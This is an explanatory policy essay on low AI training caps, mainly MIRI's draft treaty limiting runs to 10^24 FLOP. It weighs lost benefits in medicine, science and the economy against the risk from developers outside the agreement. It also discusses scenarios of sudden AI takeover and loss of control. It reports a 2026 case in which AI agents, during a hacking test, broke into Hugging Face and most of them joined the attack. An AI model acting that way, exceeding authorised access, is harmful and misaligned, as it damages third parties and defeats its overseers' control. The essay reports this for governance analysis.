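# Low AI training caps: the objections from lost benefits and from developers outside the agreement

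## What a low training cap is, and the two objections to it

A training cap is a legal limit on the computation that a developer may use to train one AI model. It applies while a model is being made, whereas most rules on AI cover how people use a finished system. A low cap is set well below the computation used to train the strongest existing models, so nobody could lawfully repeat those training runs. Researchers have proposed caps since 2023 because they fear that some future system will escape human control. Critics answer that a low cap gives up medical, scientific and economic gains, and that states or firms outside an agreement to impose one would keep training larger models and take the lead.

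Almost all of today's notable AI systems are neural networks, which use billions or trillions of numbers to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. In training, as Aguirre describes it in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised in 2025), a computer repeatedly adjusts those numbers so that the network scores better on some task. Engineers don't write the resulting behaviour line by line, and people are not very good at working it out from the numbers.

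This tweaking takes arithmetic, and one arithmetic operation by a computer is called a FLOP (short for floating-point operation). The scale of a model's training is measured by the total FLOP used, and models trained with more computation can usually do more. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power behind top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years. The most capable models at a given time are called the frontier.

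Training compute totals are so large that they are usually written as powers of ten, which makes the differences between them look smaller than they are. A run of 10^24 FLOP cost around a million dollars at 2025 prices. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about a billion dollars.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

The main example of a low cap comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty text with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they want to postpone it until someone can build it safely.

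Members of the agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold. For runs between 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Sixteen H100s, the Nvidia chips the draft uses as its reference, cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full capacity, they would reach the Monitored Threshold in about a week and the Strict Threshold in two years.

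Existing models would stay in use. Post-training, meaning further training that changes what a trained model can do, would have its own limit of 10^23 FLOP. The draft also exempts some uses and restricts AI research.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, which acts only by consensus. Other states would join through a mix of incentives and pressure. The halt would last until alignment research (roughly, research on getting AI systems to want what people want them to want) had been succeeding for years, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They also say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

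By mid-2025, by their count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP. Two of these, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP), were near the frontier at the time. Both are open-weight models, meaning that anyone with the hardware can download their trained parameters and run them. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4.

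### Other limits, and lines that ban nothing

MIRI's number appeared earlier in *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), which recommended a global cap at 10^24 FLOP, then around the training compute of ChatGPT. Only a single international institution would have been allowed to exceed it. Most later proposals have set higher caps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) tabulates the limits and lists a ban at 10^27 FLOP in both Aguirre's essay and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024), a plan to prevent superintelligence for twenty years.

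The same table lists a ban at 10^25 for Al Ramiah and colleagues. Their paper mentions 10^25 as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger "higher scrutiny", which sounds milder than a ban. But Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the stricter reading is probably fair.

Governments have set compute thresholds at similar numbers, but a developer who crosses one takes on more obligations and may continue training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes such thresholds as an initial filter. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP counts as one with "systemic risk". President Biden's executive order, no longer in force, required reports starting at 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53 also uses 10^26 to define a frontier model, according to a reader's comment on a MIRI post. In each case, the threshold determines which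 developers have duties, such as the reporting and evaluations discussed in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

| Training FLOP | Source | What follows above the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | Ban |
| 10^24 | Miotti and Wasil | Ban, except for one international institution |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban, as Koopmanschap and Barten read it |
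| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Legal duties |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | Legal duties |
| 10^27 | Aguirre; *A Narrow Path* | Ban, with licensing from 10^25 |

MIRI's limit is better compared with the other bans than with the EU's limit, which is only ten times higher, a rather misleading figure. A limit of 10^27 FLOP is a hundred times above the threshold that GPT-4 was the first to cross, so it mainly limits further growth, whereas MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is below what companies have already used to build models.

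### Why anyone would set the limit below the frontier

MIRI's team would prefer to limit what AI systems can do. But *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, when a dangerous model may already be impossible to contain. A limit on training FLOP is a rough substitute. Better data or algorithms give a stronger model for the same FLOP, and the effect of computation spent on post-training, or while the model is running, is hard to predict. However, a developer can estimate the FLOP before training begins, and inspectors can check the estimate.

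The right limit would then depend on how many FLOP it takes to produce a superintelligence, or a system that can do AI research by itself, and nobody knows that number. Scaling laws, the measured regularities that link computation to performance, predict a quantity called loss, which is roughly how badly a model guesses text it has not seen. Someone would still have to work out what level of loss corresponds to the ability to, for example, run a research programme. The laws also hold algorithms and data fixed, but both keep improving. MIRI uses an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given capability fall about threefold each year, a trend called algorithmic progress, and the team suspects that the recent pace is faster.

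A limit that is too low leaves "a huge amount of value on the table", in MIRI's words, but one that is too high might lead to an irreversible catastrophe. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff with almost no idea how far away it is, and argues that the driver should brake. It therefore proposes a limit below the frontier, at a scale where people have already trained and used models without causing such a catastrophe.

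Not knowing what scale is dangerous doesn't by itself justify a cap of 10^24 FLOP, however. The dangerous scale could be as low as 10^20 FLOP, as another commenter on the post thought possible. One H100 can do that much computation in little over a day, and no inspectorate could enforce a cap that low. The choice of 10^24, which MIRI itself calls a gamble, rests on the record of existing models plus a margin for progress. That margin is thinner than it looks, because MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years after the draft. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a run at the Strict Threshold after two years would match one of about 9 × 10^24 FLOP with 2025 methods, roughly double the compute that went into DeepSeek-R1.

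A critic can also object that the analogy assumes there is a cliff. A driver who only suspects one, and who needs to get a sick passenger to hospital, might slow down without stopping.

### Sudden takeover

Whether to stop or only slow down depends a good deal on the kind of accident one expects. With most technologies, accidents happen one at a time, so a regulator can start with a loose limit and tighten it as accidents are investigated. That approach fails for sudden takeover, in which an AI system gains lasting power over humanity so fast that there is no usable warning and no chance to correct the mistake.

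Scher and colleagues describe one route to something like a sudden takeover, in which AI systems take over AI research and produce substantially superhuman successors within months or a few years. A process lasting years would presumably give some warning, so a sudden takeover is the fastest version of what they fear. They do not claim to know the odds, but they report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These are opinions about something that has never happened, and neither figure is specific to sudden takeover, but they make the possibility hard to dismiss.

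If it is a real possibility, the harm may come before any release. A dangerous system exists once its training has gone far enough, and a company can run it internally, for tests or for its own research, long before a customer sees it. Approval at the point of sale would come too late, which is why Scher and colleagues want to stop training runs before they start.

It also follows that there is no second attempt, as the draft's comparison with nuclear weapons helps to show. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built the bomb anyway, and the world has lived with those four exceptions. But the creation of a superintelligence, according to the draft's commentary, "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

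A superintelligence built in any country endangers people everywhere, because if it gains power over humanity, that includes people in countries that banned such systems. Scher and colleagues rate the danger of a single superintelligence in the hands of a state outside the agreement as comparable to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange.

### The two objections

The objection from lost benefits can start from the MIRI team's own belief that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would stop anyone from training on that scale again, so it would forbid work that MIRI thinks was harmless when companies did it. Future models might bring larger benefits. Aguirre, who himself favours a cap, lists the hopes of those who pursue superintelligence: cures for all diseases, an end to ageing, and breakthroughs in energy. Even if we discount these hopes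 heavily, some benefit remains. If better models would speed up even a few treatments, people who could have been saved will die in every year of delay, and MIRI's team talks of decades. The cap would impose this loss every year to guard against an event that nobody has seen and whose probability nobody can measure.

The objection from outsiders requires even less disagreement with the cap's supporters. An outsider is a state or firm that the agreement does not bind. If advanced AI built anywhere endangers everyone, one capable outsider that ignores the cap leaves the danger in place, while the members still lose all the benefits the cap rules out. The cap may even make things worse, because the developers who stay out will tend to be the least worried. Less careful developers would then take the lead in AI and gain whatever military and economic power comes with it.

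Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues give these figures as a reason for global enforcement, but a critic who doubts that global enforcement can work will read them as a reason not to start a pause.

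Scher and colleagues at MIRI concede much of both objections. They acknowledge that their plan would give up beneficial AI capabilities and the American technological lead. They also expect it to be expensive for industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets through inspections, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They think the race to superintelligence is worse. People still disagree about how large these drawbacks are and whether the cap would improve safety enough to justify them.

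Anyone judging the objections should estimate what a cap would sacrifice before arguing about whether the sacrifice is justified. That means sorting what a limit at 10^24 FLOP would stop from what people could keep using, then estimating what the stopped part is worth in medicine, science and income. The next step is to weigh the deaths that a delay might cause against the risk of catastrophe, and to ask whether a higher or shorter cap would lose less. Then come the questions about developers outside the agreement, which are who could pass the cap and how soon, whether members could hold them back, and whether rivals would take the lead. It is best to leave until last the question of which objections survive if sudden takeover is a real possibility, because the answer changes the weight of nearly every earlier estimate, and anyone who starts there will be tempted to skip the estimates.

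## Sorting what the cap would stop from what it would leave in use

MIRI's draft agreement would limit training, so chatbots already in use could keep running when it took effect. Scher and colleagues count running existing services such as ChatGPT among the legitimate uses of AI chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a declared facility, where inspectors, cameras or power readings would show whether the chips were training something forbidden. People with smaller machines could keep running open-weight models without telling anyone.

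The draft would still put some limits on the use of existing models. If inspectors can't tell whether a cluster is running a model or training one, the operator has to power it off. The Executive Council may also limit yearly chip production to enough for replacing old chips and expanding modestly, and the draft restricts work on faster or more efficient AI chips. A model from 2025 could stay in service for decades, but the hardware running it would hardly improve, so its use would probably spread more slowly and cost more than it would without an agreement.

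### Changing an old model or training a new one

Owners could also modify existing models, within limits. The draft counts "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force" as post-training, which it allows only with approval between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP and bans above 10^23 FLOP.

*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses a standard approximation that training FLOP equal about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the word fragments or other small units of data that a model reads in training). By this formula, 10^23 FLOP would be enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 170 billion tokens. That should be plenty to teach the model a specialism, but far too little to rebuild it.

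DeepSeek-V3, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and xAI's Grok 4 were all released before the draft came out, and all three could stay in use. DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the Strict Threshold, and gpt-oss-120B took about five times the threshold. Outside estimates for Grok 4 are around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or some 500 times the threshold. The models' owners could add further training worth up to a thirtieth of the original run for DeepSeek-V3, but only a five-thousandth for Grok 4. Nobody could repeat any of the three runs or train a successor on that scale.

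The ban on new general models would also cover some small ones. *UberWeb* lists the training compute of fifteen language models, most of them small. One is Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and can run on a good laptop. Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the same run would be illegal under the draft. Qwen3-4B took 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the Strict Threshold. Two of the fifteen models are above that threshold, and the other thirteen would have needed approval. A developer could still make a new 8-billion-parameter model by stopping at about 20 trillion tokens, though it would presumably be somewhat weaker.

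Runs that need approval could use only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the agreement's technical staff, the Coalition Technical Body, would maintain. MIRI expects the Whitelist to admit algorithms that existed before the agreement. Inspectors would treat a newer algorithm in the submitted code as a sign that someone had broken the research rules. The technical body could also ask for copies of a model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Nobody would check the code for runs below 10^22 FLOP, but the research rules would still apply to them.

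According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a threshold of 10^24 FLOP is the most cautious choice but may create unnecessary regulatory burdens. MIRI's draft would require paperwork starting at 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of that threshold.

### Scientific and medical models

A rule meant to stop superintelligence could also restrict narrow AI systems, which are built for one field, such as protein structure prediction. The draft deals with this in two places, which give different protections.

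Under Article IV, on training, the technical body (CTB) can grant carve-outs, which are exemptions for particular kinds of work. The article gives medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations as examples, and also allows carve-outs for anything else "deemed safe by the Director-General", who heads the CTB. A carve-out can permit "training runs larger than the Strict Threshold with CTB oversight", or give runs between the two thresholds "a presumption of approval". The United States and China could each veto a carve-out. Until the CTB grants one, a cancer model is subject to the same limits as a chatbot.

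Article VIII, on research, is more permissive. It leaves research on particular uses of AI unrestricted, such as "medical diagnosis, scientific discovery, or industrial automation", provided that the work does not push general abilities towards superintelligence. The draft also lists drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling among the work it permits and encourages. But these permissions cover only the subject of the research, so the FLOP limit could still constrain a team studying drug design when it trained a large model.

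The cap would not affect most biology teams. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Compute estimates exist for only a small subset, and they range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. A small protein model such as AMPLIFY-120M, which took 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP according to *ProtModernBERT* (2026), would not need approval. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* reports that xTrimoPGLM-100B, one of the larger models, took around 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so a similar run would need approval.

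Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3, which predict molecular structures, can be placed only roughly. Epoch AI finds that the top protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, use about ten times as much training compute as the top specialised models, such as AlphaFold. The largest protein language models used about 10^24 FLOP, which suggests 10^23 or less for either AlphaFold. If so, neither would reach the Strict Threshold, but a new training run of the same kind might need approval.

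Two well-known models exceed the limit. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) puts the training compute of ESM3, which generates proteins, at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about 7% over the Strict Threshold. The paper gives this figure for the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, but that looks like a mistake. Training a model of that size on one pass through the 771 billion tokens of data would take only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, if that model was trained on a little more than two passes through the data.

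Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe two versions of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. The large version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, and the small one has 7 billion and was trained on 2.4 trillion. The approximation above gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the large version, more than twice the limit, and about 10^23 for the small one. These numbers are rough because Evo 2 has an unusual design, but *C3P* (2026), a paper on bacterial gene regulation, applies the same formula to DNA models, including the smaller Evo 2.

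| Model | Training FLOP | The same run under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| AMPLIFY-120M | 1.6 × 10^21 | Free |
| AlphaFold 2 and 3 | Perhaps 10^23 or less | Free or needs approval |
| Evo 2, small version | About 10^23 | Needs approval |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | About 6 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10^24 | Banned without a carve-out |
| Evo 2, large version | About 2.2 × 10^24 | Banned without a carve-out |

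All of these models could stay in use, since they already exist. Whether a successor to the large Evo 2 could be trained would depend on the carve-out. Evo 2 can help to judge whether a mutation in the breast-cancer gene BRCA1 is harmful, which sounds like medical technology. It can also generate a yeast chromosome from scratch, which sounds less medical. The Director-General could approve both. But if a genomics institute went ahead without authorization, it would be presumed under the draft's definitions to be trying to build a superintelligence.

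If the technical body granted few carve-outs, biology would perhaps not lose much at first, but the carve-outs would matter a great deal in an agreement meant to last for decades. Epoch AI thinks that the supply and quality of data hold biological AI back more than computing power does. About one in five of the models in its database (253 of 1,196) adapt an existing model, which the cap would still allow within the post-training limit. But the ESM3 team found that the abilities of its protein models grow predictably with compute, as Latent Space, a technology podcast, reported in May 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind the top specialised models has lately grown 2.2-fold a year. From 10^23 FLOP, that growth would bring them to the Strict Threshold in about three years.

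An automatic exemption for models trained only on biological data would be simple to write and would remove most of this problem. These models are an unlikely route to superintelligence, so exempting them would add little to the risk that most concerns MIRI. But they could help someone design a pathogen. President Biden's order set the reporting threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequences at 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times lower than for other models. A government worried about bioweapons might therefore want to keep the approval step.

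That step would be a heavy burden for university groups, which produce most of the publicly documented biology models and would have to go through the same approval process as a large AI company.

### Why the draft also restricts research

The draft restricts research on training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers methods for training outside monitored facilities and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Officials would sort each topic into "controlled" research, which governments monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish.

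A cap without these rules would lose its effect as algorithms improved, and consumer computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

Progress can also come in jumps, which worries them more because a jump might give little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An approach other than today's neural networks might need far less computation.

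Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They hope the damage outside AI will be negligible, but expect the rules may have to be fairly broad within AI. They also concede that their definition of AI may be too wide, since it could include spellcheckers.

A critic can question the boundary between general and specific work, as Evo 2 illustrates. Its team trained it with a new architecture, StripedHyena 2, which ran up to 1.3 times as fast as a highly optimized transformer on sequences of 16,000 tokens and three times as fast on sequences of a million. This could count as genome research, which the draft encourages, or as research on more efficient training, which it may forbid. A comparable invention made after the agreement would not be on the Whitelist, so a biology team could not use it above 10^22 FLOP unless the technical body added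 it. The category of narrow AI is also open to dispute. *The Case for ESM3* argues that European law should treat the protein model ESM3 as general-purpose.

The draft lets officials adjust the boundary as cases come up, which would help them correct mistakes. But the Director-General could also widen the restrictions at once, for thirty days, on security grounds. A cautious laboratory would probably avoid even permitted work near the boundary, which would make the loss larger than the list of banned topics suggests.

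There is also a free-speech objection, which can draw partly on precedents in the draft's own commentary. American law has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, writes it down. Whether the Constitution allows this is unsettled, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. The United States also used arms-export rules to hold back civilian cryptography until 1996. Scher and colleagues cite those rules as evidence that states can restrict research. But encryption now protects ordinary shopping and banking, so a critic can use the same example to argue that states restrict the wrong things.

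The ban may also be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies would notice a large secret project, but a few people working on an alternative approach with ordinary hardware might escape attention. The ban would then mostly restrict researchers who publish openly, who are presumably not the most worrying ones. The reply is that the ban would still delay progress even if some people evaded it, because most researchers want legal, paid work, and progress slows a lot when funding and publication stop. That seems right for steady progress, but it is less reassuring about the rare jump, which might need only a handful of people.

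Supporters of the cap should probably count the research rules among its downsides. The effect of these rules is the hardest to measure because, unlike the training runs that the cap forbids, the ideas that people never have as a result can't be counted.

### What a later starting date would leave in use

The draft contains no list of permitted models. Any model that exists when the agreement takes effect can stay in use, so what remains available depends on the starting date. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's records was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and Epoch projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. An agreement that took effect in late 2026 would therefore leave in use a couple of dozen models trained with more than a hundred times the computation that the cap allows, compared with one if it had taken effect in early 2025.

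This seems to weaken the objection from lost benefits with every month of delay, though the models of late 2026 may not all qualify as the "current, safe AI applications" that Scher and colleagues say they want to keep accessible. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running, so controlling training looked sufficient.

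That judgment is harder to repeat after the events of 2026. In July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical, the level above High on the company's own scale for cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

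None of this shows that Astra could take over the world, and Scher and colleagues distinguish a permanent loss of control from catastrophes that humanity can probably survive, such as large cyberattacks. But their threshold for controlling a model's use is lower than the ability to take over. They write that governments must control use as well as further training once a trained model could cause catastrophic harm simply by running, or could substantially automate AI development. With its safeguards removed, Astra might plausibly meet the first condition, and anyone drafting an agreement today would have to settle whether it does before promising that every existing model could stay in use.

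Controls on use would also be more intrusive than controls on training. Inspectors can check whether chips are training a new model much more easily than they can check what an existing model is doing for its users. Scher and colleagues warn that checking use would become harder and more expensive as models improved, and perhaps impossible. It is already too late to prevent the use of open-weight models, because anyone may have a copy. A government could more easily restrict a model that runs only on its developer's servers, for instance by limiting its riskiest abilities to approved users. A late start would therefore probably let people keep the models of 2025 on the original terms and the strongest models of 2026 on stricter ones.

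The loss from a cap is the difference between a future with the cap and one without it, so a forecast of everything AI will do for medicine or the economy overstates it. A hospital that uses a 2025 model to draft letters to patients can go on doing so, and the value of those letters isn't part of the loss. Neither is the value of a new protein model trained with 10^21 FLOP. The estimate should include what larger general models, new algorithms and better chips would have added, plus the value of scientific runs that fail to get a carve-out. If governments also had to withdraw or restrict some of the strongest existing models, the estimate should include the value of the uses lost.

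This difference is close to zero on the first day and grows because a world without a cap would keep moving further ahead. If it grew by the same amount each year, the total loss over thirty years would be about 900 times the loss in the first year.

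## Estimating the medical, scientific and economic losses

Nobody can observe the models that a cap would prevent, so an estimate of the loss has to start from a forecast. In one of the boldest, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei predicts that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he has a commercial interest in AI. But he gives reasons that outsiders can check, and in September 2026 he called on AI companies to slow down.

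### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei measures his timeline from the moment somebody builds what he calls powerful AI. This would be a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for weeks and to run laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei stresses that, besides analysing data, the copies would choose the experiments, direct the people or robots who carry them out, and invent new methods.

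Amodei expects a large effect because he thinks that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Many of these discoveries are tools, such as genome sequencing or CRISPR, which lets researchers edit genes. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it for general gene editing. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. Amodei guesses that powerful AI would make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

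He doubts that anyone could get a hundred years of progress in one year, because cells and animals grow at their own pace and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Good data are scarce, living things are complicated, and laws and habits slow progress further. He also says that his list of likely results will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

Amodei thinks AI could help reduce cancer death rates by 95%. He notes that they have been falling by about 2% a year, a pace that would reduce them by 18% in ten years and 87% in a hundred. If he is right about how much AI could speed up medical progress, a cap that prevented the speed-up would forgo most of the difference between 18% and 87%. He also expects AI to help prevent Alzheimer's and nearly all natural infectious diseases, and perhaps to double the human lifespan.

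The few scientists who have made more than one big discovery are doubtful evidence that greater intelligence would lead to many more discoveries. Scientists who make one big discovery get money, equipment and the best students, which would help them make a second even if they were no cleverer than their rivals. It is also easy to say in hindsight that someone could have found CRISPR editing sooner, because nobody lists the equally odd bacterial sequences that led nowhere.

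Counting the whole compressed century as a loss from the cap also overstates the loss. Powerful AI, as Amodei describes it, is very close to what Scher and colleagues call superintelligence, which the cap is designed to prevent. Amodei's essay describes a world where "everything goes right", so the expected loss is the value of that world multiplied by the chance that somebody builds such a system and keeps it under control.

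More modest gains from better models don't depend on that chance, and there is now some evidence about them. If the agreement had taken effect in November 2025, when MIRI's team published its draft, it would almost certainly have stopped the training of the models behind the best-known AI discoveries of 2026. Those discoveries are therefore a small, noisy sample of what a cap would have prevented in its first year.

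### Drugs still have to go through trials

A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, according to *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025). Tests in people and regulatory review usually take about half of that time or more.

Rentosertib, a treatment for a lung-scarring disease, is one of the better documented drugs that AI helped to design. Xu and colleagues reported a trial with 71 patients in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025). After twelve weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while the 17 on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but the groups were small, the margins of error overlapped, and the trial was mainly designed to test safety. Other candidates have done worse. Recursion, an American company,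 used AI to identify an existing compound, REC-994, as a possible treatment for a disease of blood vessels in the brain. It tested the compound on 62 patients and dropped it in 2025, when longer follow-up did not confirm the early signs of benefit.

Both companies relied mainly on specialised AI systems for choosing biological targets, designing molecules or reading cell images. These systems probably need far less computation than the cap allows, so an objector can't count their drugs among the losses.

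General models have started to help too. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person company. *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the founder used Claude to coordinate experiments at 11 outside laboratories and had a first positive result in mice within 18 months. Seven mice treated for a rare muscular dystrophy had nearly twice the grip strength of four untreated ones. However, the researchers did not assign the mice at random, they tested the treated mice at least four months after the untreated ones, and nobody had yet reviewed the report on the experiment. Claude also made mistakes, at least three of which reached the laboratories in emails that people had checked and sent.

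Some of this help would remain available under a cap. According to Anthropic, by October 2025 Claude had already cut the time that the drug company Novo Nordisk needed to document a clinical study from over ten weeks to ten minutes. But ten weeks is under 2% of a twelve-year project, so the overall saving is small.

Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop, including seven for trials and review. If better AI cut the other five years to one, the drug would arrive after eight years, a third sooner. Even if AI designed the molecule instantly, trials and review would still take seven years. On these numbers, patients would miss almost no new drugs in the first seven years of a cap, because the drugs that better models might have designed would still be in trials or review. The loss would start after that and grow. Better diagnosis and medical advice from general models could reach patients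 much faster, so that part of the loss would start almost at once.

Amodei answers that trials take so long mostly because most new drugs barely work. He has a point, because the number of patients needed to detect an effect rises with the inverse square of its size. A drug that worked ten times as well could, in principle, be tested on a hundredth as many patients. Amodei points to the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which regulators approved in nine months, and thinks that about a year from start to finish is realistic for a very good drug.

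But the vaccine trials went quickly partly because so many people in the placebo groups soon caught the disease. A strong effect doesn't shorten trials much when a disease develops over decades or when the trial has to detect rare side effects. If none of 300 patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Regulators who insisted on ruling out rarer harms would need larger trials, however clever the drug's designer was. An excellent drug would probably take less than seven years, but most drugs would probably take more than one.

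### What better models found in 2026

Better models should bring benefits sooner in mathematics than in medicine, because a proof requires no experiments on cells, animals or patients. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased internal model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from a test on roughly 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing each. If each family counts as one problem, the model produced results for about 9% of the problems.

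OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. The company corrected 14 more, and its representative said it had released about half of the results without fully verifying them, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. For many of the others, OpenAI supplied a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

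A stronger result followed in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was a Lean file of 17 million lines, which volunteers checked within a day. The organisations around Lean and its mathematical library Mathlib confirmed that the file proves the right statement, ran it through several independent checking programs, and declared "full confidence" in it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge gave Claude much of the credit, writing that it "far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mint reported in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, according to *AI #196*, an issue of Zvi's weekly AI newsletter.

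Claude is a general model, and OpenAI's internal model probably is too. A cap in November 2025 would therefore have delayed at least some of these results, which is the best evidence that the scientific loss would be real. A critic could fairly say that the cap's supporters would have deprived the world of a proof that mathematicians had wanted for 167 years.

The practical harm of waiting is harder to see. Mathematicians had long ago worked out many of the consequences that would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true. A delayed theorem can also still be proved later, whereas a patient who dies waiting for a drug gets nothing from its eventual discovery. A narrow system that only wrote Lean proofs might qualify for one of the draft's exemptions, though inspectors could hesitate because mathematical skill is also useful in AI research.

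The biological discoveries of 2026 are less clear. In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced an enzyme system from viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times's *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, some 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and chose 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a row of short repeats beside one such gene, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. Nobody knows yet what the system does, and other scientists had not reviewed the work when Anthropic released it.

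Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He had shared unpublished drafts on the enzymes with Claude while using it for his work, and he worried that Anthropic had trained later models on those drafts. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic denied this and said that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and knew of no earlier publication.

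The dispute over credit hardly affects the estimate of the loss. Mestre's group already had the enzymes, so other scientists would have got them without Anthropic's search, perhaps a little later. The loss from the cap in this case would have been the delay until his group published.

The search also relied heavily on running many agents at once, which seems to have mattered more than the speed of each one. Together, the agents spent about 20,000 hours on work that Anthropic estimates would take an expert weeks or months. A team could also run many agents on older models, though the draft's limits on chip production would make this more expensive.

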